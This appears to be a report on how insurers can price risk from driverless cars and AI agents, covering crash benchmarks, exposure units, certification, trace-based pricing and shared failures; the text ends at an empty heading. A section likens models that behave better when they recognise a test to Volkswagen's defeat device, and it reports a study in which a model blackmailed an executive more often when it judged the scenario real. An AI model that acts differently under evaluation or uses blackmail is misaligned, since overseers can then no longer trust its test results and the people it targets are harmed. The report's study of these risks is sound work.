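Swiss Re could build its benchmark because American drivers have to buy liability insurance. If insurance were optional, the people who bought it might drive better or worse than everyone else. Some people drive uninsured illegally, but insurers' records still include most drivers. Those records also go back years before the first driverless taxi, so the insurers who compiled them had no reason to make Waymo look good or bad.

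Compulsory cover also supplied a common threshold for counting crashes. Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of accounts and guess what a reasonable person would have done, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. With insurance claims, the victim decides whether to file, and the same kind of policy pays for human and computer drivers alike. The threshold isn't perfectly equal, since two neighbours may settle a dented door in cash while a company's claims department records it. That difference would make Waymo look worse than it is.

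The calculation also needed Waymo's mileage, which the company publishes voluntarily, as no insurance law requires it. Other companies release little or nothing. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes in the Institute's final count, and Zoox had ten, counting those with and without a driver, but nobody outside those companies can turn the numbers into rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) also complains that researchers cannot compare companies without mileage. An insurer can demand a fleet's mileage before agreeing to cover it and use that to calculate a rate, but it has no duty to publish the result.

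### The insurers who are not convinced

NAMIC, the US National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, says its members write 53% of American motor insurance. It holds that insurers still lack credible loss data on how often automated cars cause losses, how much the losses cost, what causes them and what repairs cost. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC sees no basis for pricing automated miles differently from human ones until insurers have those data. The report appeared on 7 July, about two weeks before IIHS released its study.

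The objection is hard to sustain on frequency for Waymo's fleet. The claims, the Institute's count and Waymo's analysis use different records of human drivers and different definitions, and Waymo's rate is much lower in all three. NAMIC has raised doubts about how complete and reliable the industry's reports are, and both the Institute and Waymo rely on Waymo's mileage and its reports to NHTSA. But to erase a 68% reduction, Waymo would have to have hidden about two serious crashes for every one it reported.

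NAMIC's other three points are stronger. Two injury claims, both still open, are not enough to establish an average cost per injury. Liability claims also leave out damage to the automated car itself. Odom (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Technology and the Insurance Impact*, a NAMIC analysis, warns that even minor collisions will bring new costs for recalibrating sensors and that many repair shops may lack the equipment. Odom also points out that fully driverless vehicles operate only in ride-hailing, freight and delivery services, whereas most of NAMIC's members would be insuring family cars that drive themselves some of the time and are repaired at the nearest garage.

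The *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), written for a Senate hearing in February, supports the AV Safety Data Act. The bill would make every company report its total miles on public roads, its injury collisions and its unplanned stops, including any that block emergency vehicles. The association also wants insurers to have "timely, complete and useful" data for underwriting and setting rates.

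The bill would fill the gap in mileage data, so anyone could calculate each company's crash rate. It would provide much less information about repair costs, which insurers will mostly have to learn from their own claims. An insurer that waits for credible loss data before it covers automated cars will not collect any, so the first insurers to cover them will have to set prices partly by guessing.

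### Other fleets and other roads

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, or to places where Waymo does not yet operate. Another company's cars have different sensors and software, and its taxis may work in different neighbourhoods at different hours. Waymo's own record covers several years in which its software changed. The cars in the Institute's study also did not use motorways without a driver. Nearly half of their crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

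Self-driving cars are especially hard to judge in a new city, where they have driven few miles. In Austin, the Institute found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, who had 3.5 crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate was based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. The 95% interval for a count of two is again 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own analysis showed 84% fewer injury crashes there.

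An underwriter who covers Waymo in a new city also has to decide which figure from other cities to use, and the percentage reduction in crashes can mislead. In San Francisco, Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to its own figures. Human drivers in Los Angeles have 2.49 injury crashes per million miles, so an insurer that applied the same reduction there would expect about 0.25 from Waymo. Waymo's actual rate in Los Angeles is 0.86, about three and a half times as high.

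The discount measured in one city is a poor guide to another because most of the variation between cities is in human drivers' crash rates. Across the five cities, the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86. The insurer would have done better to apply Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 to Los Angeles and add a margin. It could not have done the same for Zoox without first obtaining Zoox's mileage.

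## Measuring how often AI agents cause losses

Researchers could divide Waymo's claims by the miles driven and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers in the same postcodes. An insurer covering an AI agent has very few claims to count, no equivalent human rate to compare them with, and no obvious unit to use in place of miles.

### What to count instead of miles

Insurers typically estimate how active a business is from its size or revenue. Trout and colleagues call these measures crude, because a firm that occasionally uses agents to summarise documents can have the same revenue as one whose agents answer every customer call. A company's use of agents can also jump when it moves one from a pilot into everyday work, well before the change shows in its accounts.

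Trout and colleagues would rather count tokens or requests to the model. A token is a word or part of a word, and model providers already count tokens because they usually bill by them. But two agents can carry very different risks per million tokens, as an example with invented figures shows.

- One agent summarises reports, using 10,000 tokens for each. A million tokens produce 100 summaries. One in 100 is badly wrong and wastes £20 of somebody's time, so the expected loss is £20.
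- The other pays invoices, using 2,000 tokens for each. A million tokens produce 500 payments. Only one in 1,000 goes to the wrong account, but each mistake costs £400, so the expected loss is £200.

The payment agent makes a tenth as many mistakes per task, but its expected loss per million tokens is ten times as high. If its developer switches to a model that reasons for longer and uses 10,000 tokens per payment, the expected loss per million tokens falls to £40, although each payment is as risky as before. Trout and colleagues note that reasoning models inflate token counts in this way, and that token counting varies between providers.

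| Unit | Who can count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Anyone with the accounts | Two firms with equal revenue may use agents very differently |
| Users | Deployer | One user can start thousands of tasks |
| Tokens | Model provider | Longer reasoning raises the count without adding any work |
| Tool calls | Provider or deployer | A search and a deletion each count as one |
| Tasks | Deployer | "Clear out old records" could mean one deletion or 400 |
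| Monitored episodes | Whoever holds the trace and the customer's details | Outsiders can rarely see enough to check the count |

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes the monitored episode as the unit of insurance. An episode is one task by one agent for one customer, together with its trace and the property it could damage. The paper proposes this unit because the same command can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank. An episode describes the risk well, but each is so specific that an insurer still has to group similar ones before it can calculate a rate.

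For an agent with one job, the best substitute for the mile is probably a unit the business already counts, such as a payment, a booking or an insurance claim. That unit keeps its meaning when the model changes, and it also applies to people doing the same job. A general office assistant has no such unit because its tasks vary too much, from drafting a birthday message to changing a customer's bank details.

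### The missing human benchmark

For office work, the nearest equivalent to drivers' compulsory insurance is professional liability insurance, which covers people such as solicitors and accountants when their mistakes harm clients.

Professional indemnity insurance records would make a poor benchmark because insurers usually price this cover on fee income and type of work. Suppose a solicitor charges £1,000 to handle a house sale, an AI agent charges £100, and one sale in 200 leads to a claim in either case. The solicitor has 5 claims per £1 million of fees and the agent has 50, so the agent looks ten times as dangerous only because it charges less.

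The records also leave out mistakes that led to no claim. If a clerk pays the wrong supplier and a colleague gets the money back, no insurer hears of it. Most clerks, schedulers and customer-service staff have no liability policy of their own, and their employers pay for their errors.

A better benchmark would require records of how often people do a task and how often it goes wrong. Trout and colleagues report that deaths from anaesthesia fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Researchers could calculate those rates because hospitals record both operations and deaths, but few offices record how many invoices their clerks get wrong.

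A company could still make its own benchmark by checking a few thousand of its clerks' payments before an agent takes over. Afterwards it may be too late, because no clerks will be doing the job under the old conditions.

Human records are more useful for estimating the severity of losses than their frequency. Trout and colleagues point out that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted material creates much the same legal exposure as an employee who does. The same goes for leaked data or bad financial advice.

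### Using tests until claims arrive

Until there are enough claims to calculate how often AI agents cause losses, Trout and colleagues want insurers to estimate it with performance tests. These measure how often an agent fails at realistic tasks under ordinary conditions. To find out how bad a failure could be, they would use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the agent misbehave. General benchmarks are less useful for these estimates because they compare models on standard questions, and the results are a poor guide to how one company's agent will perform.

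Unlike old claims, tests apply to the agent as it is now, and they can tell apart two agents built on the same model.

The results would go into a pricing formula:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − profit margin)

| Term | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Cost of a failure | Past incidents, comparable human mistakes, red teaming |
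| Probability | Failures per unit of use | Performance tests, and later claims |
| Exposure | Amount of use | Requests, tokens or similar data |
| System | Adjustment for design and safeguards | Audits and technical details |
| Sector | Adjustment for the industry | Underwriter's judgement, since mistakes in finance cost more than in stock control |
| Accumulation | Charge for losses that many customers suffer at once | Models of shared failures |
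| Profit margin | Insurer's share of the premium | Insurer's choice |

Suppose a lender's voice agent takes 100,000 calls a year, gives harmful advice once in 20,000 calls, and costs £3,000 each time. The expected loss is £15,000. The insurer multiplies it by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for finance and 1.1 for accumulation, then divides by 0.9 to leave a 10% profit. The premium is £22,000. (All these figures are invented.)

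The multipliers can easily count the same thing twice. If testers had the safeguards switched on, the rate of one in 20,000 already reflects them, and the 0.8 gives the lender a second discount. Without the 0.8, the premium would be £27,500. The sector multiplier also double-counts if the £3,000 came from mistakes in finance. Trout and colleagues describe the formula as a schematic rather than a finished method, and it has no separate term for the insurer's expenses.

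Red teaming also sets only a lower limit on how badly an agent can fail, not the upper limit they expect. If testers trick an agent into leaking 1,000 customer records, the test shows that it can leak at least 1,000, but a better attacker might get a million.

A red team also doesn't measure how often harm will happen. Suppose one attack in 100 succeeds against the lender's agent. The lender should expect a successful attack about once a decade if it gets 10 hostile callers a year, but ten a year if it gets 1,000. The insurer therefore needs to know how many people will try, which can't be learned by testing the agent.

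### Are incidents growing more slowly than use?

Trout and colleagues also tried to find out whether AI was becoming safer per unit of use. No public data give an absolute incident rate, so they compared how fast incidents and use grew between 2023 and 2025.

The incident index averages four series: public reports in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic about matters such as banned accounts and removed content. The usage index combines the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed, and business spending on models, which counts double. Over the two years, incidents rose to 3.8 times their starting level (roughly 100% growth a year) and use rose to 19.3 times (roughly 350% a year), so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

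Trout and colleagues removed each data series and each pair of series in turn, and the ratio still fell in 44 of the 45 versions. In the exception, which relied only on the companies' disclosures, the ratio rose sharply, partly because some 2023 figures were missing.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their index. It has only three yearly data points and covers mostly consumer use, while their concern is agents in businesses. Companies have reason to hide their failures. The index counts banned accounts alongside harm that happened, though some bans may represent harm that was prevented. News outlets may also stop reporting familiar mistakes, which would make AI look safer. Trout and colleagues conclude little more than that use is growing faster than incidents.

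The narrowest comparison is less encouraging. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about 12%. Better detection could have hidden a larger improvement. Either way, an underwriter could not use this ratio to set a price, because the risk from a chatbot message is a poor guide to the risk from an agent that moves money.

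The index is the work of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the lead author's employer, which sells this kind of cover.

### AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs policy

AIUC has put testing into practice through AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can require companies to take particular steps to get certified.

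The AIUC-1 standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Some requirements concern how a company sets up its agent. Examples in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* include limits on the data an agent can reach and safeguards against showing one customer's data to another.

Control D002, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, requires outside experts to test for hallucinations, or invented facts, at least every three months. The company must keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence. A related control calls for technical safeguards such as filters that check an agent's answers against source documents. Of the four standards Trout and colleagues compare, only AIUC-1 requires an agent to reach specified scores.

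The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says AIUC starts the certification process by helping the company fix gaps in its policies and technology. AIUC then tests the working system for hallucinations, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, harmful output and prompt injection. An audit follows, and organisations such as BSI, the British standards body, carry out the part covering policies and controls, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

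Fixing problems before the test is good for safety, but it means that AIUC tests agents it helped prepare. AIUC also wrote the standard and has a commercial interest in the insurance. An outside auditor reduces this conflict of interest but cannot remove it while AIUC runs the technical tests.

ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced on 11 February that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on the AIUC-1 standard. The standard had gained controls specific to voice agents only the month before, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). ElevenLabs said that its agents had undergone 5,835 tests modelled on real AI failures, in 14 risk categories, and that such tests give insurers the "empirical risk profiles" they need. It did not name the insurer or disclose the policy limit, premium or pass rate.

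Without the pass rate, outsiders can work out only the best case. If the agents failed none of the 5,835 tests, the true failure rate on tests like these could still be as high as about one in 1,950, at 95% confidence. If the tests were spread evenly, each category would have about 417, and passing all of them would rule out only failure rates above about one in 140 in that category. Because the tests were attacks rather than ordinary calls, neither figure is a failure rate per call.

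It is also unclear how far the results apply to any particular agent. Businesses have built more than three million agents on the ElevenLabs platform, each with its own instructions and access to data. ElevenLabs says that its safeguards take a customer's agent up to 75% of the way to certification, so the customer has to do the rest. Certification took four weeks for one customer's agent, which handles property enquiries.

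AIUC has not published a formula that turns test scores into premiums. A certificate can help an insurer decide whom to cover, but it cannot justify different prices for two agents that both passed. If the pass mark were a 1% failure rate, an agent that fails 0.1% of the time and one that fails 0.9% of the time would get the same certificate. To price the two agents differently, the insurer would need their scores, which Trout and colleagues want policyholders to share in exchange for lower premiums.

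### Do good scores mean fewer claims?

No published study links the test scores of AI agents to insurance claims. Trout and colleagues treat this link as an open question, and expect insurers to learn from the first years of cover which tests best predict claims.

The same doubt applied to crash tests for cars. IIHS researchers answered it for side impacts by comparing test ratings with deaths in real crashes. When another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars rated "good" were about 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated "poor".

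A similar study of agents would need many customers. Suppose 6% of businesses with low-scoring agents make a claim each year, compared with 3% of businesses with high-scoring agents. An insurer would need to track about 750 businesses in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Several insurers might have to pool their data, which would require them all to use the same tests.

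### Pricing from the agent's own actions

Xu and colleagues estimate losses from what an agent does at work instead of from a separate test. Their method, trace-economic underwriting, turns an agent's trace into an expected loss in three steps, using fixed rules that a customer or claims adjuster could inspect.

The first step sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting.

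The second gives each action a risk score. The most important ingredient is irreversibility, which runs from 0 to 1. Reading a file scores 0, changing a file that has saved earlier versions 0.10, sending an email 0.80, completing a payment 0.90 and permanently deleting something 1.00. The rest of the score depends on how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when in the task the action comes, and how clearly a log would show that the agent caused the harm:

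action score = irreversibility × (weighted sum of the other four)

An action's score is its irreversibility multiplied by the other factors, so an action that changes nothing scores zero. The score for the whole trace is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of a figure for the worst actions, so a single dangerous command can outweigh many safe ones.

The third step converts the trace score into a probability of failure and then into money:

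expected loss = probability × attribution × insurer's share × average loss above the deductible, up to the policy limit

Attribution reduces the figure when it would be hard to prove that the agent caused the loss. The deductible is the part of each loss that the customer pays.

In one example, a coding agent has to fix how a program reads dates and then update a live database. Eight of its ten actions are reads or checks, which score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081, and updating the live database without a trial run scores 0.621.

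- Trace score: 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290
- Probability of failure: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6 × 0.290)) = 22.1%
- Expected loss on a stake of $29,200: $6,453
- Premium: 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324

The $18,327 is an estimate of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and the $50 covers administration. Nobody would pay $12,324 to insure ten steps of work when an engineer could review the update for about $80. The method therefore also includes an alert that stops the agent before a risky action. In this case, the alert would have gone off just before the database update.

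The result depends heavily on how the 40% part of the score is calculated. The example uses the single worst action, but elsewhere Xu and colleagues define that part as the average of the worst fifth, which for ten actions means the worst two. Under that definition, the probability of failure would be about 13%, the expected loss would be about $3,800, and the alert, set at 15%, would not have gone off.

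### What the pricing results prove

Xu and colleagues tested their prices on a synthetic portfolio of 25,000 episodes. A single price for every customer of the same AI product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per episode. Pricing from the trace reduced that error to $569.

Most of that improvement reflects how they built the data. For each invented episode, they drew a hidden probability of failure. They created the agent's actions by adding a little random noise to that probability, and calculated the correct price by multiplying the same probability by an average loss. The trace therefore closely tracked the correct price. The experiment shows that the method can recover a risk that is visible in the trace, but not how much of the risk is visible in real traces.

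The single price was also a weak baseline. In the simulation, an average financial task has an expected loss of about $75,000 and an average document task about $300. The four types of task are equally common, so the average expected loss is about $20,000 per task, and a single price charges document customers far too much and financial customers far too little. An insurer could correct most of that by asking what the agent is for, without reading any traces.

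The method did less well on real traces. Xu and colleagues scored 5,000 recordings of coding agents trying to fix software and checked whether failed tasks had higher scores. The result was 0.637, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, meaning that a failed task had a higher score than a successful one about 64% of the time. A neural network that read the sequence of tools reached 0.676, but its scores would be harder to explain to a customer.

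The trace score alone reached only 0.548, and Xu and colleagues say a calibration with two adjustable numbers accounts for the rest of the 0.637. But when that calibration converts scores into probabilities, it can only keep the tasks in the same order or reverse that order. It cannot raise 0.548 to 0.637, so something else in the model must account for the increase.

Failing a task is also different from causing a loss. An agent may give up on a software bug without harming anything, or fix the bug but also delete a customer's files.

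An expert reviewed 300 real traces and accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged, which offers some reassurance about the rules. However, the reviewer could see the suggested labels, which makes agreement more likely than labeling from scratch. The reviewer fully endorsed the reasoning about losses in 54% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues say the review supports the direction of their labels but not the dollar amounts, which they based on public incidents because insurers' claims data were not available.

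They also prove a theorem about when trace pricing can be relied on to beat a single price. Other things being equal, the number of past episodes an insurer needs grows roughly in proportion to

*d* ÷ Δ²

where *d* is the number of features that describe a trace and Δ is how much the extra information could improve the price. A defined role, with fixed tasks and permissions, keeps *d* small. If a role has 10 features per step and at most 20 steps, *d* is at most 200. With 100 features and 500 steps it could be 50,000, and the insurer might need 250 times as many episodes.

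Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers should cover agents only in defined roles, because a general-purpose agent has no such limit. The theorem gives a number of episodes that would be enough, but a better method might need fewer, so it doesn't prove that pricing a general-purpose agent is impossible. The stronger argument is practical. If an agent may do anything, the insurer cannot tell which past episodes resemble next year's work.

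### Agents that behave differently when tested

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had used software to defeat emissions tests. The software detected when a diesel car was being tested in a laboratory and reduced its emissions during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by measuring the exhaust while the cars were being driven.

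Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour on purpose, but a language model may learn to spot the clues without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling them apart, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for chance.

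A good test score can be misleading, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In an experiment for *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 model a chance to blackmail an executive in an invented company. The model did so in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. The scenario was extreme and the runs may have differed in other ways, so an insurer shouldn't assume the same ratio for routine work such as processing invoices.

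Ordinary differences between tests and real work may matter more. Test invoices tend to be legible and complete, while real ones include bad scans and invoices from suppliers that have just changed banks. Trout and colleagues warn that an agent may refuse a harmful request at first and give in by the tenth message, so short tests can miss the problem. Developers may also tune an agent to the tests it has to pass.

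The best way to measure how often agents cause losses is to check their real work. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to rely on frequent audits at first, then on data from model providers about how customers use their agents. An insurer could also pick completed tasks at random and pay somebody to check them. Because the insurer would choose the tasks after they were done, the agent could not behave better only on the ones being checked.

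Random checks can miss rare mistakes, so it makes sense to check more of the tasks that could cause large losses, such as payments to new bank accounts, and then adjust the overall error rate to account for the extra checks. A reviewer can also miss an error that becomes obvious only when a supplier complains.

### Estimating the risk of one payment agent

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent to pay its clients' invoices. The agent can only read invoices and make payments from the clients' accounts. If it pays the wrong person and the firm can't recover the money, the client claims against the firm. The firm's insurer covers those claims.

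| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Payments a year | 40,000 | Assumed |
| Wrong payments in a test of 12,000 invoices | 6 | Assumed |
| Error rate in the test | 1 in 2,000 | Calculated |
| Real error rate compared with the test | 1.5 times | Assumed |
| Wrong payments a year | 30 | Calculated |
| Share that lead to a claim | 10% | Assumed |
| Claims a year | 3 | Calculated |
| Average claim | £4,000 | Assumed |
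| Expected loss | £12,000 | Calculated |
| Insurer's expenses | £3,000 | Assumed |
| Charge for uncertainty | £5,000 | Assumed |
| Profit share | 4% | Assumed |
| Premium | £20,833 | Calculated |

The premium comes to about 52p per payment, before any charge for a fault that affects many firms at once.

The expected loss is much less certain than the table suggests. Six errors in the test are consistent with a true average of between 2.2 and 13.1, which alone puts the expected loss between about £4,400 and £26,000. If the real error rate is also between one and three times the test rate, and between 5% and 20% of errors could lead to claims, the expected loss ranges from about £1,500 using all the low figures to about £104,000 using all the high ones. All three figures are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but more tests would settle only the first of these three uncertainties.

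The firm's old records could also help estimate the share of wrong payments that lead to claims, because a wrong payment made by an agent may be as easy to recover as one made by a clerk. If clerks made 200 wrong payments in the past and 20 led to claims, the share is probably between 6% and 15%.

A year of real use would help most. Suppose the firm checks its accounts against suppliers' statements and finds 30 wrong payments, three of which lead to claims. Using the 30 errors and the clerks' records, an insurer could estimate the expected loss at between about £5,000 and £26,000, even when combining both low figures or both high figures. An insurer that knew only about the three claims would have a range of about £2,500 to £35,000.

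## Estimating how large losses are and how many arrive together

The bookkeeping firm's insurer assumed an average claim of £4,000. If the true average were £40,000, the expected loss would be £120,000 a year instead of £12,000, even though the agent made no more mistakes. The premium also left out the risk of a fault that might affect many firms at once. Motor insurers know from long experience what a claim costs, and they rarely face thousands of crashes with the same cause. Insurers of AI agents start with much less experience of claim costs and are much more exposed to a single fault causing many claims.

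### What a crash costs

Most car claims are for repairs, injuries or deaths, and insurers have decades of payment records for each. In England, judges consult published guidelines that give a range of compensation for each type of injury. A broken arm costs about the same to treat whether a person or a computer was driving, so an insurer of driverless taxis can use many of the figures from claims involving human drivers.

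The average cost per claim can still rise as crashes fall. Suppose human drivers have 90 minor claims at $5,000 and 10 serious ones at $100,000, an average of $14,500. Software then prevents 80 of the minor claims and five of the serious ones. The average for the remaining 15 claims is about $36,700, although the total has fallen from $1.45 million to $550,000. An insurer has no reason to mind a rise of this kind. (Waymo's early claims showed no such shift. Two of its 11 were for injuries, compared with 26 of the 104 expected from human drivers.)

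Other causes of higher costs could reduce the savings. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi incidents put autonomous vehicle risk models under pressure* points out that fewer incidents may not reduce an insurer's exposure if repairs become more complex and claims more expensive. Claims can also cost more when the defendant is a technology company, which can pay whatever a jury awards. A careless driver in California may have $30,000 of cover and few assets, so the victim's lawyer often has little to gain from going to trial. *Automated Vehicles* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, adds that product liability claims bring in more defendants and commercial policies with higher limits.

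American insurers call a very large jury award, usually one above $10 million, a nuclear verdict. In October 2026, Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* reported a leading underwriter's warning that lower injury rates may not curb robotaxi liability losses in US courts. A Casualty Actuarial Society task force had already suggested in 2018 that actuaries consider both huge falls in claim frequency and increases in severity as claims move to product liability, according to Actuarial Review's *autonomous vehicles hit bumps in the road*.

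A few such awards could cancel a large improvement in safety. Suppose human drivers would have 10,000 injury claims at $25,000 each, or $250 million in all, and a driverless fleet covering the same distance has only 1,000. At the same average cost, the fleet saves $225 million. Tesla's share of the compensation in *Benavides v. Tesla* was $42.6 million. Six awards of that size among the 1,000 claims would wipe out the saving. (Punitive damages would often fall on the company itself, because several US states do not let insurers pay them.)

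A policy limit usually protects the insurer from most of an award like that. But in many states, an insurer that unreasonably refuses to settle within the limit can owe the whole award.

Actuaries usually deal with rare, enormous claims by capping them. When they average a fleet's own claims, they count each one only up to a limit, such as $500,000, then add a charge for losses above that limit, based on a much larger set of claims. For driverless taxis, the best available set is probably lawsuits against haulage companies, which are also businesses facing juries over traffic injuries. The match is imperfect because lorries do more damage and have a driver to blame. Private settlements make a better set harder to build, because actuaries at other companies can't see the amounts.

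Even so, insuring driverless cars may not cost more overall. Goldman Sachs expects autonomous cars to halve insurance costs (Rogelberg, 2025, *Goldman Sachs predicts autonomous cars will slash insurance costs by 50%*). Both forecasts could be right if most years are cheap and a few are very expensive.

### What an agent's mistake costs

AI losses range from the CAD 812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) concludes from this range that a premium for AI coverage is a guess.

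The range is a poor guide to losses from agents because it mixes very different events. Anthropic's settlement was over how it obtained and used books, not over anything a model did for a customer. Allen also cites the engineering firm Arup. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes describes how Arup lost about $25 million after criminals impersonated its executives on deepfake video calls and an employee was fooled. A motor insurer would not average the cost of dented bumpers with that of factory recalls, and an insurer of agents can also sort losses into classes.

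| Loss | What determines the cost | Existing cost records |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken payment | Amount sent, less what comes back | Good, because clerks make the same mistake |
| Leaked personal data | Number of people affected, lawyers, fines | Good, from cyber insurance |
| Bad advice | What the customer lost by following it | Good for professions that carry liability cover, poor elsewhere |
| Deleted data | Rebuilding the data, plus lost sales | Partial, because lost sales vary greatly between businesses |
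| Defamation | Damage to a reputation | Poor, because there are few AI cases |
| Death | The victim's age, dependants and earnings | Good on the value of a claim, poor on whether an AI company owes it |

An insurer should not treat the amount a plaintiff demands as the cost of a claim. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for defamation and wants at least $110 million over false statements in an AI search summary, but a court might award much less or nothing.

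Families have also sued AI companies over deaths, including that of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Trout and colleagues think such cases could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, partly because the defendants are rich and the victims young. Because these cases concern chatbots, an underwriter can reasonably leave them out when covering an agent that pays invoices, but not when covering one that talks to the public.

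Trout and colleagues believe that the worst losses are getting worse, citing cases from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. Some of that increase would happen as the number of losses grew, even if the typical loss stayed the same. If losses vary a lot in size, the largest of 10,000 will usually be bigger than the largest of 100. The more useful evidence is that agents now have access to things that cost more to break.

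The insurer can limit some of these losses through the agent's permissions. If the bookkeeping agent needs a person's approval for any payment above £10,000, no single mistaken payment can cost more than that. But software can repeat a mistake quickly. Suppose the agent misreads a supplier's new bank details and sends 300 payments of £4,000 to a stranger before anyone notices. The total loss is £1.2 million. The firm's policy has a deductible of £5,000 per loss and a limit of £1 million per loss.

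- If each payment is a separate loss, all 300 fall below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing.
- If they are one loss, the insurer pays £1 million.

Policies contain aggregation clauses to settle whether related losses count as one, but lawyers have fought for years over the meaning of words in them such as "event" and "related act". Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies spell out what makes errors related, for example whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

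### One fault in many places

Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the chance that one cause produces losses under many policies. Human drivers create little of it, apart from pile-ups and icy roads, because one driver's lapse does not make another driver careless. Driverless cars create more because they share software. In November 2026, Waymo suspended freeway driving after California imposed new restrictions (Carlson and Lung, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*, 2026). Several of its cars had entered a construction closure (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

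That episode also shows why the risk is manageable. Suppose a bad update causes one injury crash per 200,000 miles in a fleet that drives a million miles a day. If the company takes two days to notice the problem and park the cars, there will be ten crashes. At $500,000 each, they cost $5 million, which would hurt an insurer but not bankrupt it. The losses stay limited because each car can hit only what is near it and parking the fleet stops the crashes. A hacker taking control of thousands of cars at once would be much worse, because the damage might be done before anyone could park them.

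Agents have fewer natural barriers of this kind. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold over 80% of the market for models that businesses build on, according to Trout and colleagues. If a bookkeeper in Leeds and a hospital in Ohio use agents that run on the same model, a flaw in that model would affect both on the same day. Three cloud companies also supply about 60% of the computing that agents run on. Agents also share popular tools that have flaws of their own. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked sensitive customer records from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.

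A provider can withdraw a faulty model, just as Waymo can park its cars. In 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, about a week after releasing it. But withdrawing a model, unlike parking a taxi, may itself do harm by leaving thousands of businesses unable to answer customers or pay suppliers. Some of those businesses will have insurance against interruption. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and Trout and colleagues put the American losses at tens of billions of dollars.

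Losses may fall short of the worst case for several reasons. Most agent developers keep a second provider's model ready as a backup, and each provider runs several models that fail in different ways. Trout and colleagues, writing in 2026, also note that developers patch and rebuild much of the technology quickly, so hidden flaws have less time to spread. Attacks that could in principle hit every agent at once had not caused a major loss by then. That record should give an insurer little reassurance, because a disaster that happens once in 50 years would usually not appear in three years of data.

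Courts can also make losses accumulate. One appeal ruling that widened developers' liability would raise the cost of claims under every policy already sold, for cars or for agents. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped cause the near-collapse of American liability insurance in the 1980s.

Agents can also influence one another. Trout and colleagues describe a study in which two agents faced the same scam. Both correctly judged it fake, but then agreed with each other instead of checking independently, and became too confident that their system was safe. A larger feedback loop seems to have formed around Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users coaxed it into playing an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot picked up those posts in later conversations, and the character became easier to bring out.

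No episode of this kind has lasted long or caused catastrophic losses, according to Trout and colleagues. An underwriter should still be wary of treating a company's 200 agents as 200 independent chances of a mistake. If the agents adopt one another's judgements, some mistakes will come in clusters, even when nobody has changed the model. Automated vehicles don't pose this risk, since a Waymo does not start running red lights after seeing another do it.

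### The arithmetic of a shared failure

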